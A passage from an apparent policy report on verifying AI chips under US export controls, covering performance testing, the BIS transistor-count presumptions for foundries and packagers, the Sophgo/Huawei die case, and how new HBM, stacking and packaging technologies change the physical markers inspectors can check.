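A large matrix multiplication is a better test, but it measures the speed achieved, while TPP uses the theoretical peak, which doesn't depend on power limits, input data or differences between individual GPUs. Ujeniya and colleagues ran 64-bit matrix multiplications on groups of 16 H100s and H200s, 50 times on each GPU at every power limit from 200 to 700 W. The two models have the same theoretical peak, but at the same power limit the H100 was slightly faster, because the H200's memory used more of the available power and its compute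 units slowed down. Raising the limit from 200 to 400 W brought large gains, while each further 100 W above 500 W added only about 10%. Individual GPUs of the same model also differed noticeably, and the choice of input data could change the power draw by up to 100 W.

Speed on a real task does not reveal how many units are active either. *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* modelled how fast an H20 would run a small language model with different numbers of active units. Going from 102 to 104 units raised the predicted throughput by 12%, but the next 22 units added only 5%. The jumps presumably occur because software divides the work into blocks, and the rest of the chip can sit idle while a few leftover blocks finish.

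A measured speed is therefore a lower bound on TPP. If a chip performs 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second in a test, its TPP is at least 11,200, even if the datasheet lists a lower figure. Showing that a chip's TPP is below a threshold is harder, because a slow result could come from poor cooling, immature software or a setting that the maker can change later.

### The American testing requirement

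The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on exports to China requires the more difficult kind of proof. A laboratory must confirm that TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity in the package are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. The laboratory must review every shipment before export, but it may test a representative sample that it selects itself.

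The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. No company with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country may control it. The bureau can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters who relied on that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

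The rule does not prescribe a test method or a sample size. A sensible laboratory would probably combine several kinds of evidence, for example by having the chip report its active units, measuring the clock under load, running matrix multiplications in each number format, and comparing the results with the maker's description of the circuits. All of these are necessary, as the H20 illustrates. A laboratory that used only the H20's unit count and clock would estimate a TPP of about 10,000. A speed test would give a much lower result but would not show whether a permanent limit caused it.

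The right sample size depends on what the laboratory is looking for. If an exporter has misdescribed a whole model, testing one chip is enough to reveal it. If 1% of the chips in a shipment are secretly faster, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of including one of them. Under Baker's formula, a 90% chance requires a sample of about 230. Electronically checking the part number and active units of every chip would take far less time than a full performance test, and could narrow down which chips to test.

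Under the requirement, an independent engineer can confirm the TPP only very late in production, about 16 weeks after the foundry makes the logic die if Epoch AI's estimate is right. A chip fabricated and packaged in Taiwan also has to travel to the United States before the engineer can measure it. By then, the maker has fixed every term in the formula and the chip is ready for its customer.

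## Transistor count and memory as legal substitutes for performance

A foundry has to decide whether it may ship a wafer long before anyone can measure the speed of the finished chips. American regulators have therefore given foundries substitutes for total processing performance (TPP) that they can check: the manufacturing process, the number of transistors and the presence of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The first version, from 2023, was too weak, and a stricter one followed in 2025. Since November 2026, the government has no longer accepted a low transistor count as sufficient evidence for designers from many countries.

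### The warning sign of 2023

When the Bureau of Industry and Security set the present performance thresholds in October 2023, it also published "red flags" for foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. Red Flag 19 covered any item with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry asked to make one had to assume that it probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed about the chip's speed. It then had to investigate the buyer and the intended use. If doubts remained, it was supposed to ask the bureau for advice or apply for a licence.

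NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and HBM, so it fits this description. But the bureau later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the thresholds in 3A090. The H100's TPP of 15,800, or about 200 per billion transistors, suggests why. At that rate, a chip would need only 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800 and 8 billion to reach 1,600.

The warning sign also required HBM, which a foundry that ships bare wafers never attaches. It did not stop a customer from having several dies, each just under the limit, packaged together elsewhere.

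### Dies made for Huawei

In October 2024, the press reported that the teardown company TechInsights had found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. Reporters traced the order to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. Outside estimates of the number of dies that got past the controls range from about 2 million to almost 3 million.

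A very large 7 nm die with HBM interfaces in its design file, ordered by the million, should have looked like an accelerator to TSMC, even though TSMC could not have learned the final buyer or the chip's speed from the wafers. The 910B's die reportedly measures about 665 mm², so roughly 80 fit on a wafer, and 2 million dies would take at least 25,000 wafers.

It is harder to tell whether the die had more than 50 billion transistors. NVIDIA's A100, another 7 nm chip from TSMC, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. A 665 mm² die would have about 44 billion transistors at that density, and could have 61 billion at the highest density usually quoted for the process. A customer might therefore have truthfully declared a number below the limit.

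In November 2024, the US government reportedly sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. TSMC reportedly began screening orders by die area and transistor count, but it has not published its limits. In its January 2025 rule, the bureau mentions shell companies and states that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips "is not hypothetical".

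### The presumption of January 2025

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. Until then, a foundry could generally treat a chip as uncontrolled unless something looked wrong. Under the new rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip has to work through several steps:

1. It checks the process. The rule covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, and any others with non-planar transistors.
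2. If the chip is covered, the company must presume that it belongs in 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres.
3. If the designer is "approved" or "authorized", its data sheet or another statement of TPP and performance density can overcome the presumption.
4. Otherwise, a qualified packager can overcome it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
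5. If neither route works, the company must treat the chip as a 3A090.a item and meet the licence requirements for it.

3A090 exempts consumer chips with a TPP below 4,800. Under the presumption about data centres, a foundry can no longer rely on that exemption just because a customer says its chip is for gaming.

The bureau initially approved 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple, but also the aircraft maker Boeing and the payments company Block. A committee of several government agencies considered each company's record on export controls, its ownership and its history of buying advanced chips, among other things.

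Authorized designers do not go through this individual vetting. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly American allies, and have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry sends to the bureau every quarter along with product names and quantities. The vetting form includes questions about whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

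This easier status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer has to apply for approval to be authorized, and authorization lasts only 180 days from the application. The bureau expected about 20 more designers to gain approval because of the extension.

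The packager can be one of 24 packaging companies that the bureau approved, or the foundry itself if it packages the chip outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that there is no equivalent list of approved foundries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these measures because the companies that make and package the chip can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used and how large each die is, and the packager knows which dies go into the package. Together they can calculate the number of transistors without asking the designer how fast the chip is.

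### The missing year

The regulation sets a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for those completed "in 2029 or thereafter", but gives no figure for 2028. The bureau probably meant the 35 billion limit to apply in both 2027 and 2028. Under a literal reading, the limit for chips without HBM would go back to 30 billion in 2028.

The law firm WSGR repeats the figures for 2027 and 2029 without mentioning that 2028 has none. It also says the packager must attest to two facts together, whereas the regulation gives two alternatives. Both readings clear the same chips in the years that have a figure.

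A later paragraph of the same note contains a more obvious mistake. Under the published wording, companies are to presume that chips with *fewer* than 30 billion transistors are covered, but the bureau's explanation in the same document refers to chips *exceeding* the limit, which is the only version that makes sense.

### Thirty billion transistors in square millimetres

The bureau does not require anyone to count transistors one by one. Its basic formula is:

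Approximated transistor count = die area (mm²) × transistor density of the process

The density is the number of transistors that can be made per square millimetre on that process, not the number in the design. For a package with several dies, the company adds up the results for each die. AMD's MI355X, for example, has eight compute dies of 110 mm² each. At 200 million transistors per square millimetre, each die comes to 22 billion, which is under the limit, but together they come to 176 billion.

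The rule doesn't list densities. The table uses rounded outside estimates for TSMC's processes, which vary from one source to another.

| Process | Density (millions per mm²) | Area at 30 billion (mm²) | Area at 35 billion (mm²) | Area at 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 | 1,207 | 1,379 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 | 385 | 440 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 | 254 | 290 |
| 3 nm | 200 | 150 | 175 | 200 |

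A single 16 nm die cannot hold 30 billion transistors because it would have to exceed the reticle limit of 858 mm². At 3 nm, a die only 50% larger than a typical phone processor can hold that many.

The permitted area depends considerably on the transistor density assumed. Some early estimates for TSMC's 5 nm process were about 170 million transistors per square millimetre, which would lower the permitted area from 217 to 176 mm². A foundry knows its own process better than outsiders do, but an inspector would want every foundry to calculate density the same way.

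The formula usually overestimates the transistor count because real designs are less dense than the process allows. The bureau accepts this, since a die that passes with an inflated count would also pass with the true one. For borderline cases, a company may instead use standard software to estimate the count from the design file, if its contract with the designer allows this. Counting transistors should at least reveal less about the design than working out its speed.

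### Six chips put through the test

The next table applies the formula to six chips, using the same densities. The areas and actual counts are published or widely reported figures.

| Chip | Process | Area (mm²) | Count by formula (billions) | Actual count (billions) | HBM | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 5 nm class | 814 | 112 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 7 nm | 665 | 61 | Not published | Yes | No |
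| Xiaomi XRING O1, phone | 3 nm | 109 | 22 | 19 | No | Yes |
| Apple M1 Max, laptop | 5 nm | 430 | 59 | 57 | No | No |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090, gaming | 5 nm class | 609 | 84 | 76 | No | No |
| Microsoft Xbox Series X, games console | 7 nm | 360 | 33 | 15 | No | Only by the actual count |

The test works as intended for the two accelerators and the phone chip. If it had applied to Sophgo's order, the foundry would have had to presume that the die was covered, even assuming the A100's lower transistor density. A customer could not have avoided that presumption by claiming that the chip was slow.

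For the Xbox chip, the formula gives more than twice the actual transistor count, so a company would need the design file to clear the chip.

Even an accurate transistor count wrongly flags the M1 Max, which has 57 billion transistors but a TPP of only about 500. Apple can still have it made without a licence, because Apple is an approved designer and can supply a data sheet. A less well-known company with the same chip could not do this. The rule therefore depends on trusted designers for nearly all large chips that are not accelerators.

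The RTX 4090's TPP of 5,285 puts it in 3A090.a. NVIDIA is an approved designer, but an accurate data sheet would still show that the chip is covered.

### Accelerators that stay below the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security considers a package below the transistor limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of chips on the market today, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The table estimates the performance of the largest die that stays below the limit on each process, assuming the performance density of an NVIDIA accelerator made on a similar process.

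| Process | Largest die below 30 billion (mm²) | Accelerator used for comparison | TPP per mm² | TPP of the die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 330 | A100 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| 5 nm | 217 | H100 | 19 | 4,200 |
| 3 nm | 150 | Rubin | 88 | 13,000 |

A small chip might not match these densities, because memory interfaces and links would take up a larger share of its area. Even so, a 3 nm die that passes the test could come close to the H100's TPP. All three dies in the table would meet the thresholds in 3A090.a if their designer intended them for data centres.

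The attestation removes only the presumption, so a foundry that knows a chip exceeds the performance thresholds still needs any licence the law requires. But the bureau introduced the test for cases where the foundry doesn't know whether a chip does.

The fixed limit also becomes more permissive as designers get more arithmetic from each transistor. In the table, the TPP that fits under 30 billion transistors rises more than sixfold from the A100 to Rubin. The increases planned for 2027 and 2029 will raise the limit and allow still more. They are presumably meant to accommodate ordinary chips, whose transistor counts are growing. A phone chip that has 22 billion transistors by the formula would reach 30 billion in under three years if its count grew by 15% a year.

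Memory has little effect on whether a package passes. Until 2027, the limit is 30 billion transistors with or without HBM, and a package with HBM and 29 billion transistors passes in every year. Yet HBM is a much better sign of an accelerator than transistor count. The bureau could refuse the attestation for any package with HBM, which would block the most capable small accelerators but also a few scientific and network chips.

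This test would not catch small accelerators that use other kinds of memory. The Groq 3 keeps its data in SRAM on the processor die, but its reported 98 billion transistors would still make it fail. The 14 nm processor bonded to DRAM that Wei Shaojun has proposed might pass, since a single die at that node holds at most about 25 billion transistors.

The January 2026 American policy on licences for China makes more use of memory, limiting DRAM bandwidth as well as TPP. It also includes a condition that foundry capacity for "similar node or more advanced" chips will not be diverted from American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

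### What the industry objected to

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all American chipmakers by revenue, sent the bureau its comments in March 2025. It mainly complained that the rule covered too many harmless chips, and it did not dispute that transistor count was a reasonable measure.

The association asked for an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for AI training. By the bureau's formula, that count corresponds to a die area of 72 mm² at 5 nm or 50 mm² at 3 nm, so even the Xiaomi phone chip would be too large to qualify. At the H100's performance density, a 72 mm² die would have a TPP of about 1,400, below every threshold in 3A090, but at Rubin's density, a 50 mm² die would have a TPP of 4,400. The association offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent, such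 as direct connections to other dies, and the proposal looks fairly safe with that condition.

The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, which let several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These wafers usually yield a few hundred dies per design. If the bureau insisted on some control, the association suggested a ceiling of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. That quantity is small for export control but might not be under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because 600 dies as powerful as an H100 would be enough for 37 clusters of the largest size the treaty would leave unmonitored. Foundries asked for similar relief for chips they make to test their own processes and never sell.

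A more fundamental objection was that, when the designer has no special status, the foundry needs the packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafers. At that point the packaging company has only a plan for the package, and it also needs technical details from the foundry to make the calculation. The attestation is therefore a promise, and someone would have to compare the finished packages with the plan to check that the company kept it. For the same reason, the association argued that a company that only tests chips, and does not decide what goes into the package, should not be able to attest.

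Designers also add "dummy" transistors, which do nothing electrically, so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. The association wanted the bureau to leave them out of the count. They do not affect the basic formula, which uses only area and density. They could affect the more exact method, because the bureau tells companies to include "both active and passive" transistors, and it is not clear whether dummies count as passive.

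The association's request about subsidiaries carries more risk. It asked the bureau to extend a packaging company's approval to all of that company's subsidiaries or, failing that, to accept the parent company's word for packaging sites in arms-embargoed countries. Unpackaged dies would then go to the places where the bureau fears diversion, before anyone had fixed the number of dies in each package.

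The bureau seems to have granted none of these requests. Its April 2026 amendment changed only the date for authorized designers, and law firms' accounts of the November 2026 rule do not mention any of the exemptions.

### The change of November 2026

The bureau's next rule, released on 16 November 2026, limited access to computing in data centres and tightened the test for foundries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways a Chinese company could previously obtain advanced computing power: renting it abroad, having chips diverted through another country, or designing its own chips and ordering them from a foreign foundry. The foundry changes target the third route.

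According to the National Law Review, a low transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in certain countries. These are the countries on three US control lists, for national security, missile technology and arms embargoes, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized. A foundry must check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a European subsidiary.

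The second change requires a foundry or packaging company to have a licence, whatever the destination, to ship a 3A090.a chip for a designer that is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives 19 November as the rule's effective date and predicts immediate disruption for designers in Israel. Israel is outside the groups of countries whose companies can be authorized, so an Israeli designer of advanced chips now needs full approval.

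| Designer | Advanced chip with 22 billion transistors, before November 2026 | The same chip now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Data sheet or packager's attestation | Data sheet; attestation too, unless the designer has ties to a listed country |
| Authorized | Data sheet or packager's attestation | The same |
| Neither, with no ties to a listed country | Packager's attestation | Packager's attestation |
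| Neither, with ties to a listed country | Packager's attestation | Licence |

The last row includes all Chinese designers, because the bureau's rules bar companies with headquarters or a parent in China from both kinds of status. According to the law firms, a foundry could have cleared Xiaomi's phone processor by its size in October 2026, but not in December. The chip's TPP is no higher than before and its wafers look the same. The bureau can still grant a licence, but a physical marker is no longer enough for the foundry to clear the chip itself.

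The bureau has good reason to trust transistor counts less. A die below the limit can be fast, several such chips can work together on one board, and the packager's attestation may come before the package exists. However, ignoring the count for listed countries also gives up its main advantage, which was clearing small chips quickly regardless of who designed them. This mostly affects phone, car and network chips that are clearly not accelerators.

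When an approved designer supplies a data sheet, the rule does not require anyone to count transistors or check for HBM, so an inaccurate data sheet could go unnoticed at the factory. But the designer can tell the factory things it could not learn by counting transistors, such as whether a die will become an H100 or an H20.

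## How new memory, stacking and optics move the markers

Until 2026, an inspector at a logic foundry could see circuits meant to connect to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but none of the memory itself. The latest generation, HBM4, changes this because a foundry now often makes one die in each stack. Other changes, most of them still only planned, would make accelerators harder to recognise, for example by removing the interposer or hiding one die under another.

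### Memory dies made at a foundry

Up to HBM3E, memory makers produced the base die at the bottom of each stack on their own DRAM lines. HBM4 doubles the width of the interface to 2,048 bits, and Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* calls it close to impossible to route that many connections on a DRAM process. That seems too strong, since Micron still makes its HBM4 base dies in-house, but a logic process also saves energy. TrendForce reports that TSMC's base dies run at 0.8 volts instead of 1.1, which cuts switching energy by about 47% because that energy rises with the square of the voltage.

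TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) describes the different choices the three main suppliers have made. HBM4E is the next, faster version of HBM4.

| Memory maker | Who makes the HBM4 base die | Plans for HBM4E | HBM4 status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | TSMC, on a 12 nm-class process | TSMC, perhaps with Intel for some | In mass production by August 2026 |
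| Samsung | Samsung's own foundry, at 4 nm | The same | In mass production since February 2026 |
| Micron | Micron | TSMC | Shipping for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin since March 2026 |

The Samsung date comes from Samsung (2026) and the Micron date from S&P Global (2026). The Intel plan comes from a Korean press report, and SK hynix responded that some of the reporting was untrue.

Each HBM stack has exactly one base die, so an inspector can count base dies at the foundry to find the maximum number of stacks that can be made from them. Samsung's HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 mm, or 141 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026). About 446 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 55 Rubin GPUs with eight stacks each. A wafer of Rubin's processor dies is enough for 32 GPUs, so a foundry making both would need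 about 57 base-die wafers for every 100 processor wafers.

A base die can be about the size of a phone processor, but it has thousands of vertical wires running through it and dense contacts on both faces. For standard HBM4, JEDEC fixes the pattern of contacts, so an inspector can compare a die with the published standard. Base dies have no use outside HBM, so they are as specific a marker as the finished stack, and they can be identified earlier in manufacture.

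The count becomes less exact after the wafers leave the foundry. The memory maker tests the base wafer, adds the DRAM dies and tests each complete stack before sending it to the packaging plant, as ServeTheHome describes for SK hynix, and some stacks fail. If a foundry shipped 10,000 wafers of base dies, or 4.46 million dies, and the memory maker understated its yield by one percentage point, that would hide 44,600 stacks, enough for about 5,600 accelerators. Counting stacks as they arrive at the packaging plant is more precise, so the base dies are more useful as an early warning and a cross-check.

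TSMC is a good place for this check because it makes both the GPU for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation and the base dies for most of its memory. SK hynix, whose base dies TSMC makes, holds about 70% of NVIDIA's HBM orders for that generation, according to reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding to HBM5* (2026). Checking Samsung's wafers would require access to a Samsung foundry, and Micron's HBM4 would not appear at a logic foundry.

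### Custom base dies

A base die made on a logic process has room for circuits that used to be in the processor. Memory makers call a stack with such a base die custom HBM. The first circuit to move is usually the memory controller. Samsung estimates that controllers take up 5 to 10% of an accelerator's area, and that filling that space with arithmetic units would raise performance by 10 to 20%.

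Samsung also wants to replace the standard interface between the memory and the processor. That interface occupies more than 8 by 4 mm on Samsung's HBM4 base die. The replacement would occupy about 8.5 by 1.5 mm, roughly 60% less area, and the matching strip on the processor would shrink too.

NVIDIA announced its own version, NVHBM, in August 2026. NVIDIA says it will use the same technology in future GPUs, and it offers NVHBM to companies that connect their own accelerators through its NVLink Fusion programme. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* reports that the only named partner is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company, and that it has not said which chip will use the memory. StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* identifies the chip as Trainium4. NVIDIA claims up to 30%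 more bandwidth than standard HBM4E, which was still at the sample stage.

Custom HBM weakens one of the best markers on the processor wafer, the HBM interface. The design file lacks the controllers, and what remains of the interface may look like the short links that join any two dies in a package, including those in multi-die server processors.

However, the missing circuits are on the base die, and a custom base die is better evidence than a standard one because it fits only certain accelerators. According to a Korean report described in Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden*, NVIDIA wants TSMC to make every NVHBM base die on its 3 nm process, whichever company supplies the DRAM. If that happens, an inspector at TSMC could count the base dies for all NVHBM, including Samsung's.

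None of this memory is in volume production yet. Samsung expects to send custom samples to customers in 2027. Micron expects to ramp up its standard HBM4E the same year and plans custom versions after that. According to Schilling's *HBM4E und HBM5*, TSMC plans to use 12 nm-class base dies for standard HBM4 and HBM4E, and a 3 nm process for custom HBM4E and HBM5.

### When memory starts to compute

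Samsung and SK hynix both want to put arithmetic units in the base die, so that work limited by memory bandwidth can be done inside the memory stack. Samsung lists this as the second phase of its roadmap but gives no date. SK hynix claims that its concept, which is not on sale, could speed up language models by as much as 5.15 times, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* (2026).

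An HBM stack whose base die does arithmetic would be hard to classify under American export law, which treats HBM and processors separately. When the Bureau of Industry and Security excluded HBM from the performance-density calculation in 2023, base dies were made on planar DRAM processes and would not have counted anyway. A base die made on a 12, 4 or 3 nm foundry process has non-planar transistors, and if it also does arithmetic, it looks much more like a logic die.

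Counting these base dies as logic would sometimes help the exporter. Without them, a package with two 800 mm² processor dies and eight stacks has an applicable area of 1,600 mm², and a data-centre chip of that area falls outside 3A090.b.1 only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 2,560. Including eight base dies of 141 mm² each raises the area to about 2,730 mm² and the TPP limit to about 4,360. Any arithmetic in the base dies would add to the chip's TPP, but a designer could keep that addition small.

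Under the transistor test for foundries, counting base dies would have the opposite effect. The bureau's formula gives a 141 mm² base die about 28 billion transistors at 200 million per square millimetre, the density used earlier for a 3 nm process. A small accelerator with 29 billion transistors is under the 30 billion limit, but would exceed it if the base die of even one such stack were counted. The bureau does not appear to have said how it would treat a base die that computes.

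### HBM without an interposer

In July 2026, JEDEC published SPHBM4, a standard for "standard package" HBM4. It keeps HBM4's DRAM dies but replaces the base die with one that needs fewer, faster connections. According to JEDEC, the new base die sends the data of four HBM4 wires over one, which cuts the data signals from 2,048 to 512.

Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* gives speeds of 22.4 to 46 billion transfers per second on each wire. At 32 billion:

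512 × 32 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s

This bandwidth equals that of an HBM4 stack at JEDEC's standard speed, and the top speed would give 2,944 GB/s. With fewer wires, the contacts can be more than 90 micrometres apart, compared with about 55 for ordinary HBM. An organic substrate can carry wiring that coarse, so the package needs no interposer or silicon bridges for its memory.

The standard also allows connections of up to 20 mm, so the stacks can sit farther from the processor. This might leave room for a second row behind the first. JEDEC says one benefit is that each processor could have more stacks.

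| Marker | Accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks | Accelerator with eight SPHBM4 stacks |
|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks in the package | 8 | 8 |
| Interposer or bridges for memory | Yes | No |
| Data connections for memory | 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Spacing of memory contacts | About 55 micrometres | More than 90 micrometres |
| Possible packaging plants | Those with 2.5D lines | Many more |

An inspector could still count the stacks, and the same memory makers would still supply them. But monitoring TSMC's CoWoS lines and their equivalents would no longer cover every plant that joins HBM to a processor. Inspectors would also have to read the design file more carefully, because one SPHBM4 stack has a 512-bit interface, the same width as the entire memory interface of NVIDIA's largest gaming die, though at top speeds the stack carries considerably more data.

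The American control on HBM should still cover SPHBM4, because it applies based on bandwidth per square millimetre, regardless of the number of wires. If the base die is about as large as Samsung's HBM4 base die, a stack delivering 2,048 GB/s has a bandwidth density of 14.5 GB/s per mm², about seven times the threshold.

Neither JEDEC nor Tom's Hardware names a company that has adopted the standard. Tom's Hardware expects it to remain niche because the base die is complicated and ordinary HBM4E will be faster. Tom's Hardware also suggests that Chinese designers without access to TSMC's packaging could gain the most. They would first need a supplier, and only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron can currently make the DRAM stacks.

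### How direct copper bonding works

Wei Shaojun's proposal to bond 14 nm logic to DRAM relies on direct copper bonding, also called hybrid bonding. The process has three steps:

1. The plant polishes the face of each die or wafer until it is almost perfectly flat, with copper pads set in glass-like oxide.
2. It cleans the two faces, lines up the pads and presses the faces together at room temperature, and the oxide surfaces stick.
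3. It heats the pair. Copper expands more than oxide, so the pads push against each other and fuse.

The contacts can be much closer together than solder allows. In a square grid, the number of contacts per square millimetre is 1 divided by the square of their spacing in millimetres.

| Connection | Spacing (micrometres) | Contacts per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SPHBM4 to an organic substrate | 90 | 120 |
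| HBM to an interposer | 55 | 330 |
| Solder inside SK hynix's current HBM stacks | 30 | 1,100 |
| Direct bonding in SK hynix's plans for HBM | 18 | 3,100 |
| Direct bonding between logic dies | 9 | 12,300 |

A speck of dust can hold the two surfaces apart and spoil many contacts at once, so the process needs conditions closer to a foundry's than to an ordinary packaging plant's. An inspector should therefore expect to find the process at the foundry or at an advanced packaging site run by the same company.

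AMD has sold accelerators with directly bonded logic since the MI300 series. NVIDIA has confirmed 3D stacking and custom HBM for Feynman, the generation it plans for 2028, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026). TSMC (2026) plans to bond two dies made on its A14 process from 2029.

Memory makers are adopting direct bonding more slowly. SK hynix said in August 2026 that it did not expect the technique to be ready for HBM4E, which leaves HBM5 as the earliest possibility. The research firm Counterpoint expects full-scale use around 2029 to 2030. Memory makers are under pressure to switch because an HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall, the thickness of a standard logic wafer, so that the processor and memory sit level under one cold plate. A stack of 16 DRAM dies fits only if each is about 50 micrometres thick, and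 removing the solder would leave room for thicker dies. Because 12-die and 16-die stacks share the same height limit, an inspector cannot tell them apart by their outside height.

### What stacking hides

Once two logic dies are bonded, only the upper one is visible from outside the package. X-rays show solder balls well, but silicon is nearly transparent to them and the copper pads are only a few micrometres across. Cutting through a sample would reveal the layers but destroy the chip. The practical time to inspect the dies is before bonding, when they are still on separate wafers.

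If the plant bonds whole wafers, the dies on both wafers must be the same size, and each pair leaves the bonding machine as a single wafer. An inspector who counted wafers only at the gate would record half as many as the foundry had printed. The difference would appear in both the foundry's production records and the bonding machine's log.

Hidden layers distort the legal measures. An inspector who measured only the top die would overestimate performance density, which divides performance by the total area of all non-planar layers, and underestimate the approximated transistor count, which adds up all the dies.

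Stacking also lets designers lower performance density without widening the chip. The bottom layers could hold cache or simple connecting circuits and do no arithmetic. The next table gives the TPP that a data-centre chip must stay below to avoid 3A090, assuming 800 mm² layers that are all non-planar.

| Layers | Applicable die area (mm²) | TPP limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 2,560 |
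| 3 | 2,400 | 3,840 |
| 4 | 3,200 | 4,800 |

The extra layers could be made on a 16 nm process, which has non-planar transistors and costs far less per wafer than a 3 nm one, so the ban on counting cheap planar dies would not exclude them. But three extra layers would at best double the permitted performance, to less than a third of an H100's, because any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is covered whatever its density. Placing the extra dies side by side would have the same legal effect and make the chip easier to cool.

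### Memory on top of the processor

The last phase of Samsung's roadmap, zHBM, puts the DRAM directly on the processor. This resembles Wei's proposal but uses leading-edge logic. Data would travel straight up through contacts spread across the whole die, so the processor would not need a memory interface along its edge, and the package would not need an interposer for memory.

Samsung projects that stacking memory on top of the processor would cut the power used for moving data by about 70% compared with HBM5. Heat is the main difficulty because the processor is under the memory, and Samsung is aiming for stacks of about four DRAM dies instead of 12 or 16. It has given no launch date.

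Samsung's zHBM would remove more markers than any other design on the roadmap. An inspector at a packaging plant would see no rows of stacks beside the processor and no deliveries of finished HBM. The inspector would have to rely on the contacts across the logic wafer, as with Wei's design. Samsung says that zHBM requires wafer-on-wafer bonding, so the inspector could also count the DRAM wafers that enter the bonding line.

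### Packages as large as a wafer

Packages are getting larger, which makes accelerators easier to recognise. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that at least 98% of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages work. High yield also helps an inspector check how many HBM stacks a plant has used. If 98% of packages normally work, a plant that reported scrapping 5% would need to explain the difference.

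The 14-reticle package that TSMC plans for 2028 would hold about ten large compute dies. If each were as fast as one of Rubin's two, the package would have a TPP of about 700,000, nearly three times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in an unmonitored cluster.

SoW-X (system on wafer) comes next, at 40 reticles. That is about 34,000 mm², so each 300 mm wafer would yield just one. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's wafer-sized systems can hold up to 64 HBM stacks. Unlike Cerebras's processor, SoW-X would consist of dies that TSMC makes and tests separately and then mounts, so the processor wafers would look the same as those for smaller packages.

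The date has already slipped. In 2025, TSMC scheduled volume production of SoW-X for 2027, and a year later it gave 2029.

Very large packages fit badly on round wafers. A 14-reticle interposer is roughly a 110 mm square, and at most three fit on a 300 mm wafer, covering about half of it. A 510 by 515 mm rectangular panel, a common size in panel packaging, would hold 16, covering about 74% of its area. Several packaging companies already use panels for smaller chips, so the sign of accelerators would be the size of each package on the panel rather than the panel line itself. TSMC's April 2026 announcement gives dates for larger CoWoS packages and SoW-X but none for panels.

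As packages grow, the number a plant makes becomes a less reliable measure of how much computing capacity it produces. One SoW-X could contain as many HBM stacks as eight Rubin GPUs. Inspectors would do better to count compute dies and memory stacks. They will also have more sites to cover. *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026) reports that TSMC is building 18 new plants, five of them for advanced packaging.

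### Light-based links

At 200 billion bits per second, an electrical signal fades within a short stretch of circuit board. Data-centre switches therefore usually convert signals to light in pluggable modules at the front of the switch. Co-packaged optics moves this conversion into the chip package, so the electrical path is very short.

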